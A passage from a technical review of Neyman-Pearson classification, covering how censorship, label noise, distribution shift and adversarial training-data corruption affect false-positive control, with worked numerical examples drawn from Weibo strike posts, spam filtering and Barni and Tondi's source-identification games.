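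The user cannot fix this by choosing a stricter threshold from the remaining data. Even a threshold at the highest surviving score has a 57% chance of letting R0 exceed 5%. The user may not notice the problem either, because the 100 surviving scores can look normal and there is no record of the missing five.

The direction of the error depends on which posts are removed and when. Suppose the calibration sample is large enough that sampling error is negligible, the limit is 5%, and someone removes 20% of class 0. The table gives R0 for the posts the classifier is later applied to.

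| Class 0 posts removed | R0 if removed only from the calibration data | R0 if removed only from later posts |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | 5% | 5% |
| The 20% with the highest scores | 24% | 0% |
| The 20% with the lowest scores | 4% | 6.25% |

If the same selective deletion affects both the calibration data and the later posts, R0 among the later posts is 5% again. Deletion therefore doesn't have to be random for an analyst who only wants to sort surviving posts, as long as censors keep choosing which posts to delete in the same way.

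For Weibo posts, a high score means the post looks irrelevant. A censor trying to suppress news of strikes has more reason to delete posts that are plainly about strikes, which have low scores. If the calibration data has been censored this way, the classifier discards fewer strike posts than the limit allows when it is used on fresh, uncensored posts. If censorship tightens after calibration, the obvious strike posts disappear and a larger share of the remaining ones score above the threshold, which can push R0 over the limit without anyone attacking the classifier.

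Xia and colleagues identify a more general condition under which selective deletion leaves the oracle unchanged. The new likelihood ratio must be a constant multiple of the old one, and the ratio's distribution must also satisfy a tail condition. A filter that deletes posts by their wording, regardless of class, meets the first requirement because it reduces f0 and f1 by the same factor at each x. But the oracle stays the same only if the share of surviving class 0 posts beyond the old boundary is still α, and there is no reason to expect that with a word filter.

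### What censors remove

Xia and colleagues argue that deletion on Weibo is close enough to random. They say censors tolerate information about small local events and step in when the number of sensitive posts passes some threshold. If so, deletion may reduce the number of strike posts while leaving their content much the same.

The largest study of deleted posts partly supports this. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. Censors targeted posts connected with protests or other collective action, whether they supported or attacked the government. Harsh criticism of the state did not make deletion more likely. Lantern, an online collection of research summaries, reports that about 80%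 of both critical and supportive posts were deleted during such events, compared with about 10% of posts on other topics. The study covered blogs and forums but not short posts like those on Weibo.

So a writer's opinion may have little effect on whether a post about a given event is deleted. But class 0 covers many events, and censors delete far more of the posts about a strike that sets off a burst of discussion than about one that few people mention. Suppose that half of all strike posts concern large strikes and half small ones, and that a classifier discards 2% of the first group and 8% of the second, for an R0 of 5%. If censors delete 80% of the posts about large strikes and 10% of the others, the distribution of class 0 changes even if deletion is random within each group, and R0 among the surviving posts rises to 6.9%.

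Other studies also find differences between censored and uncensored posts on the same topic. *Linguistic Characteristics of Censorable Language on SinaWeibo* (Ng, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) compared such posts on sensitive subjects and trained a classifier to predict deletion without relying on the topic. Readability was the strongest linguistic sign of deletion. In *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship* (2020), Ng, Feldman and Peng built a classifier that predicted deletion significantly better than non-expert humans. They do not claim that language alone determines which posts are deleted.

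*Assessing Post Deletion in Sina Weibo* (2019) reports that censors had deleted 71% of the posts about protests in its collection, but only 43% of those about rainstorms. Among posts about Bo Xilai, a politician at the centre of a 2012 scandal, deletion was statistically linked to measures of the post's image and sentiment, but not to the measure of its text.

These findings make it hard to believe that deletion is strictly random within a class. But the departure from randomness matters only if it changes the distribution of the classifier's scores. The Weibo classifiers used ten topic measures and ignored pictures and readability. If censors prefer to delete readable posts, and readable strike posts have the same mix of topics as unreadable ones, R0 does not change. Deletion concentrated on particular strikes is a more serious threat, because the topics contain the names of places and occupations.

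King and colleagues describe how writers also adapt to censorship by replacing banned words with others that sound or look similar. Such a post may survive the censors but match none of the seven search terms, so it never reaches the classifier. A limit on R0 therefore covers only the strike posts that match a search term.

### A partial test across time and place

Xia and colleagues could not test their assumption directly because they had no uncensored posts, but they checked whether a classifier calibrated on one sample stayed within its error limit on others. They trained the NP version of sparse linear discriminant analysis on Guangdong's first-quarter posts, with α = 0.1, and applied it to the other four samples.

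| Sample | R0, δ = 0.3 | Miss rate, δ = 0.3 | R0, δ = 0.05 | Miss rate, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong, second quarter | 0.133 | 0.558 | 0.094 | 0.642 |
| Guangdong, third quarter | 0.141 | 0.563 | 0.100 | 0.654 |
| Guangdong, fourth quarter | 0.109 | 0.516 | 0.087 | 0.622 |
| Inland regions | 0.106 | 0.533 | 0.078 | 0.611 |

With δ = 0.3, R0 was above 10% in all four samples. Class 0 may have changed, but one unlucky draw of calibration posts could also explain this, because all four results depend on the same posts and a δ of 0.3 accepts up to a 30% chance of exceeding the limit. Xia and colleagues do expect some real change. The city of Shantou, for example, had several taxi strikes in the first quarter, and 230 of the 2,500 posts from that quarter were about strikes there. A classifier that learned to look for Shantou would gain little from it later in the year.

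Lowering δ to 0.05 brought R0 down to 10% or less in all four samples, but detection fell by eight to eleven percentage points. Xia and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that censorship leaves the important features stable. That reading is generous, because a lower δ also raises the threshold, which leaves some room for class 0 to change. The calculation behind δ assumes no change, so it doesn't guarantee that this room will be enough, although it was for these samples.

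The pattern of the excesses is more informative and partly supports their view. Censorship tends to be heavier towards the end of the year and was especially heavy in the inland regions, yet the late-year and inland samples exceeded the limit least. If selective deletion were the main cause, we would expect them to exceed it most. Changes in which strikes people were writing about more likely explain the excesses in the second and third quarters.

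More data from varied periods also helped. When the team trained on all four Guangdong samples, with δ still at 0.05, R0 in the inland regions fell from 7.8% to 5.9% and the miss rate fell from 61% to 41%.

To test directly whether deletion is random, an analyst would need strike posts saved before censors deleted them. King and colleagues' method of downloading posts early and checking later which had vanished could supply these, and the analyst could then compare the scores of deleted and surviving strike posts. The downloads would have to be frequent, because in every category that *Assessing Post Deletion in Sina Weibo* examined, half of the posts that censors deleted were gone within three hours. Even frequent downloads would miss some posts. For a follow-up study in 2014, King, Pan and Roberts set up their own social media site in China and, according to Lantern's summary, found that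 automated review holds some posts back before they appear in public.

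## Wrong labels and shifted training data: correcting the threshold

Few users can have experts relabel every example, as Xia and colleagues did with the Weibo posts, so some labels will usually be wrong. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, cite estimates that about 5% of labels in real-world databases are wrong. These errors affect the threshold directly, because the user sets it from a calibration sample of examples labeled class 0. If the errors are random, the umbrella algorithm still keeps R0 within its limit, but it misses many more class 1 examples.

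### Why random label errors make the classifier too cautious

Let m0 be the share of examples labelled class 0 that truly belong to class 0, and m1 the share of examples labelled class 1 that truly belong to class 0. With perfect labels, m0 is 1 and m1 is 0. Yao and colleagues model each labelled class as a mixture of the true ones:

labelled class 0 = m0 × true class 0 + (1 − m0) × true class 1

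labelled class 1 = m1 × true class 0 + (1 − m1) × true class 1

The model assumes that the mislabelled items are a random sample of their true class. It also requires m0 to be larger than m1, so that the labels carry some information.

For a given threshold, let S0 be the share of examples labelled class 0 that the classifier flags, and S1 the same share for examples labelled class 1. The mixture gives

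S0 = m0 × R0 + (1 − m0) × detection rate

The umbrella algorithm uses only the recorded labels, so its guarantee applies to S0, the false-positive rate measured with those labels, rather than to R0, the true false-positive rate. Some points labeled 0 actually belong to class 1, and any useful score flags class 1 more often than class 0, so S0 is larger than R0. Holding S0 to 5% therefore pushes R0 below 5%.

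In the running example, suppose that 5% of the examples labelled class 0 belong to class 1. The threshold that flags 5% of the labelled examples rises from 1.645 to about 1.95, which lowers the true R0 to about 2.5% and detection from 64% to 52%. Roughly half of the examples labelled class 0 above this threshold belong to class 1. Yao and colleagues show a worse case with the same two distributions, where 15% of the class 0 labels are wrong. The threshold rises to 2.52, R0 falls to 0.6%, and detection falls to 30%. A larger sample with the same share of wrong labels would not bring the threshold back down.

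Labelling class 0 items as class 1 does less harm than the reverse. The mislabelled items never enter the calibration sample, and if they are a random sample of class 0, the class 0 items that remain still have the right distribution. However, the mislabelled items make the two training classes look more alike, which can make the score less accurate.

### Subtracting the effect of wrong labels

The user cannot observe R0, but the mixture equations show how far it lies below S0. The gap between them is (1 − m0) × (detection rate − R0). The difference S1 − S0, which the user can estimate, is (m0 − m1) × (detection rate − R0). Dividing one by the other gives

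S0 − R0 = (1 − m0)/(m0 − m1) × (S1 − S0)

Suppose the only labelling errors in the running example are class 1 items labelled class 0, so m0 is 0.95 and m1 is 0. The oracle's threshold of 1.645 flags 7.9% of the items labelled class 0 and 63.9% of those labelled class 1. Multiplying the difference of 55.9 percentage points by 0.05/0.95 gives a correction of 2.9 points. Subtracting this from 7.9% leaves 5%, the true R0.

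Yao and colleagues build this correction into the umbrella algorithm. When the user knows m0 and m1, it works as follows.

1. Split the examples labelled class 0 at random into three parts, and those labelled class 1 into two.
2. Train the scoring function on one part of each.
3. Score the second class 0 part, which is the calibration sample, and sort the scores. For each rank k, invert the binomial formula to find u(k), a level that S0 stays below with probability 1 − δ.
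4. Use the two remaining parts to estimate S1 − S0 at each candidate threshold, and calculate the correction. If it comes out negative, set it to zero.
5. Choose the lowest rank for which u(k) minus the correction is at most α.

When the user knows only bounds on the noise, the algorithm uses those instead. The bounds must not overstate the noise, so the assumed m0 must be at least the true m0, and the assumed m1 at most the true m1. The correction may then be too small but not too large, and the threshold lies between the fully corrected and uncorrected thresholds. If the user assumes no noise, the algorithm reduces to the original umbrella algorithm.

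Yao and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee than the original, that R0 exceeds α with probability at most δ plus several terms that shrink as the samples grow. The proof assumes that the score points in the right direction despite the noise, and that the density of the scores never drops below some positive value, which isn't true of normally distributed scores. It also requires a safety margin, subtracted from α in the last step of the procedure. With the noise of the running example and a margin of one percentage point, each of the two samples used to estimate the correction needs about 1,200 examples to bring its term in the bound below 1%.

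Yao and colleagues recommend leaving the margin out in practice, because a margin of 0.01 percentage points made almost no difference in their tests. With that margin or none, the bound on the violation probability is above 1 for every sample they used, so it guarantees nothing. The evidence for the algorithm without the margin therefore comes from simulations.

### How well the correction works

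In the main simulation, both classes follow three-dimensional normal distributions, and α = δ = 0.05. Yao and colleagues drew equal numbers of examples with each label, and the same share of labels was wrong in both classes. They repeated every setting 1,000 times and averaged the miss rates.

| Examples per labelled class | 5% wrong, uncorrected | 5% wrong, corrected | 10% wrong, uncorrected | 10% wrong, corrected |
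|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.706 | 0.685 | 0.826 | 0.697 |
| 500 | 0.590 | 0.481 | 0.743 | 0.512 |
| 1,000 | 0.534 | 0.396 | 0.663 | 0.387 |
| 2,000 | 0.491 | 0.350 | 0.651 | 0.371 |

An oracle would miss 28% here. The corrected algorithm exceeded the limit in 2.6% to 5.3% of repetitions, close to the accepted 5%, while the uncorrected one hardly ever did. With 200 examples per class and 5% noise, the correction helps little, because splitting class 0 three ways leaves about 67 examples for calibration. That is just above the minimum of 59, so the threshold has to be near the highest calibration scores.

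Yao and colleagues also used a public set of 4,601 emails, with legitimate mail as class 0. In a training set of 921 emails, they randomly flipped 3.2% of the legitimate labels and 7.8% of the spam labels, so that 5% of the emails under each label were mislabelled. With α = δ = 0.1, the uncorrected random forest missed 15.2% of spam and never exceeded the false-positive limit in 1,000 repetitions. The corrected forest missed 12.0% and exceeded the limit in 8.0% of repetitions. For linear discriminant analysis, the correction cut the miss rate from 31.4% to 22.6%.

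In an image test with vehicles as class 0 and everything else as class 1, the violation rate was 9.9%, also within the accepted δ of 10%. Vehicles were so outnumbered that the researchers had to mislabel a fifth of them to make 5% of each labelled class wrong. In all these tests, the researchers flipped the labels at random themselves, so the mixture model was true by construction.

### The danger of overstating the noise

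A correction that is too large lowers the threshold too far. In another version of the main simulation, with α = δ = 0.1, 5% of the points in each labelled class had the wrong label, and Yao and colleagues gave the algorithm various noise levels. The table shows how often R0 exceeded the limit.

| Examples per labelled class | Told 7% | Told 5% (correct) | Told 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.136 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
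| 500 | 0.218 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.324 | 0.105 | 0.012 |
| 2,000 | 0.462 | 0.087 | 0.005 |

Overstating the noise level does more harm as the sample grows. In a small sample, the safety margin in u(k) offsets the error, but the margin shrinks with more data and the error in the noise level does not. In the running example with unlimited data, a user who assumes 7% noise when the true level is 5% gets an R0 of 6.3%. If a user keeps correcting for 5% noise after the labels have become perfect, R0 is 8.4%.

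Noise estimates that are right on average also fail to keep violations at the accepted rate. Yao and colleagues gave the algorithm noise levels that varied randomly around the true values, with less variation in larger samples. R0 exceeded the limit in about 20% of repetitions at every sample size, twice the accepted rate. Violations were even more frequent with an existing estimator, published by Liu and Tao in 2016, and reached 95% in one setting with 2,000 examples per class and an accepted rate of 5%. The algorithm therefore needs someone who can confidently give a minimum for the share of wrong labels. If nobody can, the safe choice is to assume no noise and accept the lost detection.

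### Estimating the noise from the data

Noise levels are hard to estimate because the same data can have two explanations, and no amount of data labelled the same way can show which is true. Suppose that 95% of the examples labelled class 0 follow N(0,1) and 5% follow N(2,1). The 5% may be mislabelled class 1 items, in which case the right threshold is 1.645. They may also be genuine class 0 items that look like class 1, such as legitimate emails that read like advertising. The right threshold is then 1.95, and using 1.645 would give an R0 of 7.9%.

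Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, get around this by restricting how the classes can differ. They assume that the likelihood ratio has the form

f1(x)/f0(x) = exp(a + b · g(x))

where g(x) is a list of features that the user chooses, and a and b are unknown. The class 0 density f0 can have any shape. The running example satisfies the assumption, with g(x) = x, a = −2 and b = 2. If the 5% were genuine class 0 items, the ratio would not have this form, so the model rules that explanation out. Under some further conditions on the features and the noise, Zhang and colleagues prove that only one combination of noise levels and class distributions fits the data.

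The method jointly estimates the true class proportions, the probability that each example belongs to each class, and the rates at which labels flip. It alternates between two steps. The first uses the current estimates to calculate how likely each example is to belong to each true class, given its features and its label. The second uses those probabilities as weights to re-estimate the proportions, the flip rates and a logistic regression. No round worsens the fit, but the process can settle on a solution that is only locally best, so Zhang and colleagues advise running it from several starting points. To set the threshold, they weight every example by its estimated probability of belonging to class 0 and choose the point at which the estimated R0 equals α.

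The control is only asymptotic, because R0 is at most α plus an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the theorem gives no sample size at which that error becomes acceptable. In simulations with normal data and a 5% limit, R0 averaged between 5.0% and 5.2% and the miss rate was about 28%, which matches the oracle. With 5% of the labels wrong, Yao and colleagues' algorithm had an average R0 of 2.7% to 3.9% and a miss rate of 32% to 40%, even though it received the exact noise levels.

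Zhang and colleagues' method brings R0 closest to the limit, which they count in its favour. This is a weakness for a user who wants R0 below the limit with high probability, because an average right at the limit suggests that around half of the classifiers exceed it. A wrong model adds a bias that more data does not remove. When the data came from a heavier-tailed distribution that violates the assumed ratio, the average R0 was 6.2% with 1,000 examples per labelled class and still 6.0% with 5,000.

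They also compare their method with the version of Yao and colleagues' algorithm that uses bounds, and find that version as cautious as a method that ignores the noise. The comparison looks unfair, because the formulas they print for the bounds always give m0 = 1 and m1 = 0, which means no noise and therefore no correction.

Zhang and colleagues say that combining their estimates with the umbrella algorithm gives the same guarantee that Yao and colleagues prove. That is doubtful if the user simply plugs in the estimated noise levels, because Yao and colleagues found a 20% violation rate with estimates centred on the truth.

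The new method handles more than two classes. In that setting, ignoring the label noise can push an error rate above its limit instead of making the classifier too cautious. In one three-class simulation with limits on two of the classes, a classifier that ignored the noise had an error rate of about 16% on a class with a limit of 12%.

### A small trusted sample and a large doubtful one

Most of the available data may also come from somewhere other than where the classifier will be used. A weather service that wants to detect heavy rain at a new station might have local records for 40 days with heavy rain and 40 without, plus thousands of days from another region. Even if the labels are correct, both classes can have different distributions in the two places. *Neyman-Pearson Classification Under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) proposes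 a way to combine the two samples without knowing how closely they are related. It calls the small, trusted sample the target and the large, doubtful one the source.

Like Rigollet and Tong, they replace the count of errors with a convex loss that is never smaller than the count. The procedure allows for sampling error with tolerances of the form K/√n, where n is the number of examples of one class in one sample and K depends on the loss and on the richness of the family of classifiers. It then narrows the family in three stages.

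1. Using only trusted data, make a shortlist of classifiers whose class 0 loss is at most α plus the tolerance. Their class 1 loss must also be within six tolerances of the lowest that any classifier with a class 0 loss of at most α achieves on the trusted sample.
2. Find the lowest limit on class 0 loss in the source, starting from α, that at least one shortlisted classifier can meet, again with a tolerance. Drop the classifiers that fail it.
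3. Among the rest, find those that do nearly best on the source's class 1 examples and those that do nearly best on the trusted ones. If some classifiers are in both groups, choose one of them. If none is, ignore the source's class 1 examples and choose the classifier that does best on the trusted ones.

The running example illustrates the second stage, here with plain error rates and a source so large that its tolerance is negligible. Suppose the trusted sample leaves every threshold from 1.4 to 1.9 on the shortlist. Which of these thresholds remain after the second stage depends on where the source's class 0 scores are centred.

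| Centre of class 0 in the source | Limit used in the source | Surviving thresholds | R0 on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5% | 1.4 to 1.9 | 2.9% to 8.1% |
| 0 (same as the target) | 5% | 1.645 to 1.9 | 2.9% to 5% |
| 0.5 | 8.1% | 1.9 | 2.9% |

All candidates stay on the shortlist if class 0 is easier to separate from class 1 in the source data, but if it is harder, the choice shifts towards the more cautious ones. This helps keep R0 within its limit but reduces detection somewhat.

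With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the class 0 loss on the target, and therefore R0, is at most α plus two tolerances. The class 1 loss exceeds the best achievable by at most a constant times the tolerance for the trusted class 1 sample. Both bounds can be tighter if performance on the source carries over well to the target. An unhelpful source does not make the guarantees worse than they would be with trusted data alone, which Kalan and colleagues describe as avoiding negative transfer.

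The theorem requires large trusted samples, though. It applies only if the class 0 tolerance is at most 7α/16, and even then it allows a loss of up to 18.75% when the limit is 10%. With a 10% limit and 95% overall confidence, meeting this condition takes more than 21,000 trusted class 0 examples, even for the simplest family the theorem allows.

Kalan and colleagues trained a neural network to detect heavy rain in two climate data sets, with source and target data from different locations. They set a limit of 10% on R0 and used 40 trusted examples and between 50 and 950 source examples per class. Where the source was informative, the procedure kept R0 close to the limit, while training on trusted data alone exceeded it by more and missed more of class 1. Where the source was uninformative, a classifier trained only on the source had a high miss rate, and the procedure did about as well as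 training on trusted data alone. Keeping R0 close to the limit is a weaker result than keeping it below the limit, and each result averages only ten trials.

For comparison, the umbrella algorithm needs 22 trusted class 0 examples at α = δ = 0.1, so 40 are enough. A user could train the score on the source and set the threshold at the 39th lowest of the 40 trusted scores. R0 would then exceed 10% with probability 8%, whatever the source contained, and would average 4.9%. This controls R0 more firmly than Kalan and colleagues' theorem does. But it uses none of the trusted class 0 examples to improve the score, and it has no safeguard against a source that makes the classifier learn the wrong distinction.

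### When an attacker chooses which labels to flip

Zhang and colleagues list adversarial noise among the causes of wrong labels, but their method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class. Yao and colleagues make the same assumption and leave noise that also depends on the features to future work. An attacker who chooses which items to mislabel based on their content or score violates this assumption.

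A calculation for the running example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the classes were originally equal in size, the sample is unlimited, and the attacker relabels class 1 items until they make up 5% of the examples labelled class 0. The scoring function stays the same, and the corrected algorithm receives the exact values of m0 and m1.

| Class 1 items relabelled as class 0 | R0, uncorrected | Detection, uncorrected | R0, corrected | Detection, corrected |
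|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.5% | 52% | 5% | 64% |
| Highest scores | near 0% | 5% | 2.2% | 49% |
| Lowest scores | 5.3% | 65% | 9.2% | 75% |

Relabelling the highest-scoring items, such as the most blatant spam, as legitimate ruins detection if the user does not correct for the noise. These items use up the whole 5% false-positive allowance, so the threshold has to rise until it flags almost nothing else. The correction recovers most of the lost detection.

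If an attacker relabels the lowest-scoring items, the correction raises R0 to almost twice the limit α, even though the user was right about how many labels were wrong. None of these items lies above the threshold, so they do not inflate S0, but the algorithm still subtracts the amount by which random errors would have inflated it. Even without the correction, R0 slightly exceeds α because the low-scoring items dilute the calibration sample. If they make up a share s of the sample, R0 can reach α/(1 − s).

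An attacker who can relabel class 0 items can more simply give the highest-scoring 5% of them a class 1 label. This removes them from the calibration sample, as deleting them would, and raises R0 to 9.75%. Every remaining class 0 label is correct, so m0 is 1 and the algorithm makes no correction. These flips follow simple rules and do not change the score. An attacker who also optimised them against the training step could do more damage.

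Bounds on the noise are also harder to justify when someone is producing it deliberately. An expert may know from past audits that at least 3% of labels are wrong, but an attacker can change which labels are wrong without changing that figure. The restriction on the likelihood ratio is just as hard to justify, because an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can change the shape of each labelled class in ways that are attributed to the wrong cause when the model is fitted.

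A small trusted sample protects the user from much of this if the attacker cannot tamper with it and later class 0 items follow the same distribution. With 59 trusted class 0 examples, the umbrella algorithm keeps R0 at or below 5% with probability 95%, no matter how the attacker altered the training labels. If the score itself is still good, as in the running example, a threshold with the average R0 for that sample size, 1.7%, detects 45% of class 1. With 300 trusted examples, the corresponding threshold detects 55%, which is more than an unlimited sample with uncorrected random label noise achieves.

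The umbrella algorithm does not protect detection if the attacker has corrupted the score. Kalan and colleagues' procedure offers some protection, because it chooses only from a shortlist that depends on the trusted data alone. Their proof that every shortlisted classifier comes close to the limit and to the best class 1 loss uses no source data, so it holds even if an attacker wrote the source data. The attacker can still steer the choice within the shortlist, and the shortlist is wide when there are few trusted examples.

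Trusted class 1 examples at least let the user check for a loss of detection. With 40 of them and a true detection rate of 64%, the estimated rate has a standard error of about eight percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a fall to 5%, but a fall to 52% could easily be mistaken for random variation.

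## Identifying a source when the attacker corrupts the training data

A trusted sample of class 0 limits the damage from corrupted training data, but a defender may not have one. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (Barni and Tondi, 2017) studies a defender who knows how much of the training data may be fake but not which part. The defender can keep the false-positive rate within its limit by allowing for every possible corruption of that size. This lowers the detection rate, and if the attacker controls enough of the data, the defender can no longer tell the two classes apart.

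The defender must decide whether a sequence of symbols came from a source X. Class 0 consists of sequences from X, and class 1 consists of sequences from another source Y that the attacker has altered to look as if they came from X. In biometric login, for example, X is the owner of an account and the attacker submits a fake template.

### Error exponents and types

The sources X and Y are memoryless, meaning that each symbol is drawn independently from a fixed distribution over a finite alphabet, P_X for X and P_Y for Y. In Barni and Tondi's numerical example, the symbols are zero and one, and the probability of a one is 0.7 for X and 0.3 for Y.

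The type of a sequence is the share of each symbol in it. The sequences 0110 and 1010 have the same type, half ones and half zeros. A source with distribution P produces a sequence of type T with a probability of roughly 2^(−n × D(T‖P)), where n is the length of the sequence and

D(T‖P) = Σ T(a) log₂(T(a)/P(a)), summed over the symbols a

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if T equals P and positive otherwise. For a type with 30% ones and the source X, it is 0.49, so the chance that X produces exactly 30 ones in 100 symbols is roughly 2^−49. A long sequence therefore almost always has a type close to its source's distribution.

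Because these probabilities fall exponentially with length, the games set a required rate of decline for false positives instead of a fixed percentage:

R0 ≤ 2^(−λn)

The number λ is the error exponent of the false-positive rate. With λ = 0.1, the limit α is about one in a thousand for sequences of 100 symbols and one in a million for 200. The miss rate falls exponentially as sequences get longer if its own exponent is positive, and the attacker wins if that exponent is zero.

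### The game with clean training data

Barni and Tondi (2013), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, solved a version in which the attacker cannot corrupt the training data. The defender has a training sequence of N symbols from X and a test sequence of n symbols. The defender's strategy is an acceptance region, the set of pairs of test and training sequences that the defender treats as coming from the same source. Since the defender does not know P_X, the region must keep R0 at or below 2^(−λn) for every distribution that X might have.

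The attacker takes a sequence from Y and changes some of its symbols, with an average distortion of at most r per symbol. In the two-symbol example, each change has a distortion of 1, so r is the largest share of symbols the attacker may change. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker's payoff is the miss rate.

The defender may use only the types of the two sequences. This restriction loses nothing when the sequences are unaltered, because the order of independent draws carries no information about their source. But an attacker might leave a pattern in the order, for instance by changing only the first few symbols, and a test based on types could not detect it. Barni and Tondi therefore make the restriction an explicit assumption, which they need to solve the game. An attacker who chooses positions at random leaves no such pattern, so the restriction mainly benefits careless attackers.

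Given this restriction, one test is best against every attack as sequences grow long. It measures how hard it is to attribute both sequences to a single source:

h = D(test type ‖ pooled type) + (N/n) × D(training type ‖ pooled type)

The pooled type is the share of each symbol in the two sequences combined. A source with this distribution is more likely than any other to produce both types, with probability roughly 2^(−nh). The defender accepts the test sequence if h is below λ minus a correction that vanishes as n grows.

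This test is best because the limit on R0 restricts which pairs of types any test can reject. A test based on types must treat all sequences of the same type alike, so rejecting a pair of types adds the pair's whole probability to R0. Therefore, no permitted test can reject a pair that some possible X would produce with a probability above 2^(−λn). A test can reject all the remaining pairs at once without changing the exponent of R0, because the number of types grows only as a power of n.

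The resulting test rejects everything that any permitted test could reject, so no permitted test has fewer misses. This makes it a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the attacker does. The test does not depend on P_Y, so the defender does not need to know the distribution of the attacker's source. The attacker's best reply is to alter the Y sequence, within the allowed limit, to make h as small as possible.

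The attacker benefits because the defender has to learn X from data. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the attacker submits a long sequence with 50% ones. A defender who knew P_X would find a divergence of 0.126 and reject the sequence. If the defender has only a typical training sequence of the same length, h is 0.061, because a source with 60% ones explains both sequences fairly well, so the defender has to accept. With ten times as much training data, h rises to 0.113 and the defender can reject the sequence.

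Barni and Tondi show that an attacker who has only a separate training sequence from X can win with the same sources Y as one who has the defender's training data. For other sources, keeping that data secret may make the miss rate fall faster.

### Which sources can pass as X

A long sequence from Y has a type close to P_Y. If the attacker can move P_Y into the acceptance region with a distortion of at most r per symbol, the miss exponent is zero. Otherwise, the attack works only if the sequence from Y, the training sequence or both happen to be unusual, and the probability of this falls exponentially with sequence length. The indistinguishability region of X is the set of sources for which the exponent is zero.

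Barni and Tondi's formula for the miss exponent expresses this trade-off. It is the smallest possible value of

(N/n) × D(Q‖P_X) + D(P‖P_Y)

Here Q is a type that the training sequence might have, and P is any type that the attacker could then disguise as X's. The first term measures how unlikely the training sequence is, and the second how unlikely the Y sequence is. If P_Y is in the indistinguishability region, Q can equal P_X and P can equal P_Y. Both terms are then zero, so the attacker doesn't depend on unlikely sequences.

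The region is smallest when λ is close to zero, meaning the defender requires only that R0 fall exponentially, however slowly. The acceptance region then shrinks to P_X alone, so the attacker has to turn Y's distribution completely into X's. *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (2014) uses this limit to define the security margin, the largest average change per symbol at which the defender can still reliably tell the two sources apart.

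With clean training data, the security margin is the earth mover distance between P_X and P_Y. If the two distributions were piles of earth, this would be the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where the work depends on how much earth moves and how far. In the two-symbol example, the margin is 0.4 because the attacker has to change 40 of every 100 symbols from zero to one.

### Allowing for every possible corruption

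In the 2017 games, the attacker also corrupts the training sequence. In the addition game, the attacker adds fake symbols until they make up a share ε of the total. In the replacement game, the attacker chooses a share ε of the genuine symbols and replaces them with fakes. The training data is corrupt whether the test sequence comes from X or from Y, so the attack can raise the false-positive rate as well as the miss rate.

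A defender who ignored this could far exceed the false-positive limit. Suppose X produces 70% ones and the attacker adds enough zeros to make up 10% of the training sequence, which lowers its share of ones to 63%. If the test and training sequences are equally long, h for a typical genuine sequence is about 0.008. With λ = 0.005, the defender would reject nearly every long sequence from X.

The defender must therefore meet the false-positive limit for every possible P_X and every corruption of the permitted size. In the addition game, the best test considers every way of removing a share ε of the training sequence and calculates h for the rest. It accepts the test sequence if the lowest of these values is below λ, again with a vanishing correction. One of the removals takes out exactly the fake symbols, so the test always compares a genuine sequence with clean data. But the other removals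 may make sequences from other sources look genuine, so the acceptance region is wider.

The next table shows the effect in the example for ε = 10%, with long sequences and λ close to zero.

| Fake symbols added | Ones in the training sequence | Shares of ones the defender accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as X | 70% | 66.7% to 77.8% |
| Only zeros | 63% | 58.9% to 70% |
| Only ones | 73% | 70% to 81.1% |

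X's own share of ones, 70%, is in the accepted range in every row, so the false-positive limit holds. Even when the fakes do no harm, as in the first row, a cautious defender has to accept sources with 66.7% to 77.8% ones. The attacker can then shift this range in either direction, and so can get any source with 58.9% to 81.1% ones accepted without changing the test sequence.

The same reasoning applies to larger alphabets. If the fakes have distribution F, the training distribution becomes (1 − ε)P_X + εF. If the defender then removes a share ε with distribution G, what is left is

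P_X + ε/(1 − ε) × (F − G)

The attacker chooses F, and the defender has to allow for every feasible G. Let d be half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, counting every move equally. The attacker can make Y pass unaltered if d(P_X, P_Y) is at most ε/(1 − ε).

The attacker must choose the fake training samples before seeing the Y sequence they will disguise. This doesn't weaken the attack when sequences are long, because the attacker knows P_Y and the sequence's type will be close to it.

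### The blinding corruption level

The blinding corruption level is the smallest corrupted share at which X and Y become indistinguishable even if the attacker leaves the test sequence alone. For the addition game, the condition above gives

blinding level = d/(1 + d)

In the example d is 0.4, so the blinding level is 0.4/1.4, or 0.286. To see why, suppose the genuine training data consists of 70 ones and 30 zeros, and the attacker adds 40 zeros. The defender sees 70 ones and 70 zeros. The defender would see the same counts if a source with 30% ones had produced 30 ones and 70 zeros and the attacker had added 40 ones. The defender cannot tell which happened, so it has to accept both sources. The same argument holds with X and Y exchanged, so the blinding level is the same in both directions.

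In the replacement game, the attacker can shift the training distribution by ε, and the defender has to allow for a shift of ε in any direction. The total reach is 2ε, so

blinding level = d/2

This gives 0.2 for the example. If the attacker replaces 20 of the 70 ones with zeros, the defender sees 50 ones and 50 zeros. The defender would see the same data if the source had produced 30 ones and 70 zeros and the attacker had replaced 20 of the zeros with ones.

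Barni and Tondi print 0.1 for this case, apparently by mistake. Their general formula divides the sum of the absolute differences between the distributions by four. The shares of ones differ by 0.4, and with two symbols the sum is twice that, or 0.8, so the formula gives 0.2. The printed value comes from dividing 0.4 by four. Counting symbols also shows that 0.1 is too low. With 10 ones replaced, the training data contains 60% ones and the defender accepts sources with 50% to 70%, so it would still reject Y, which has 30%.

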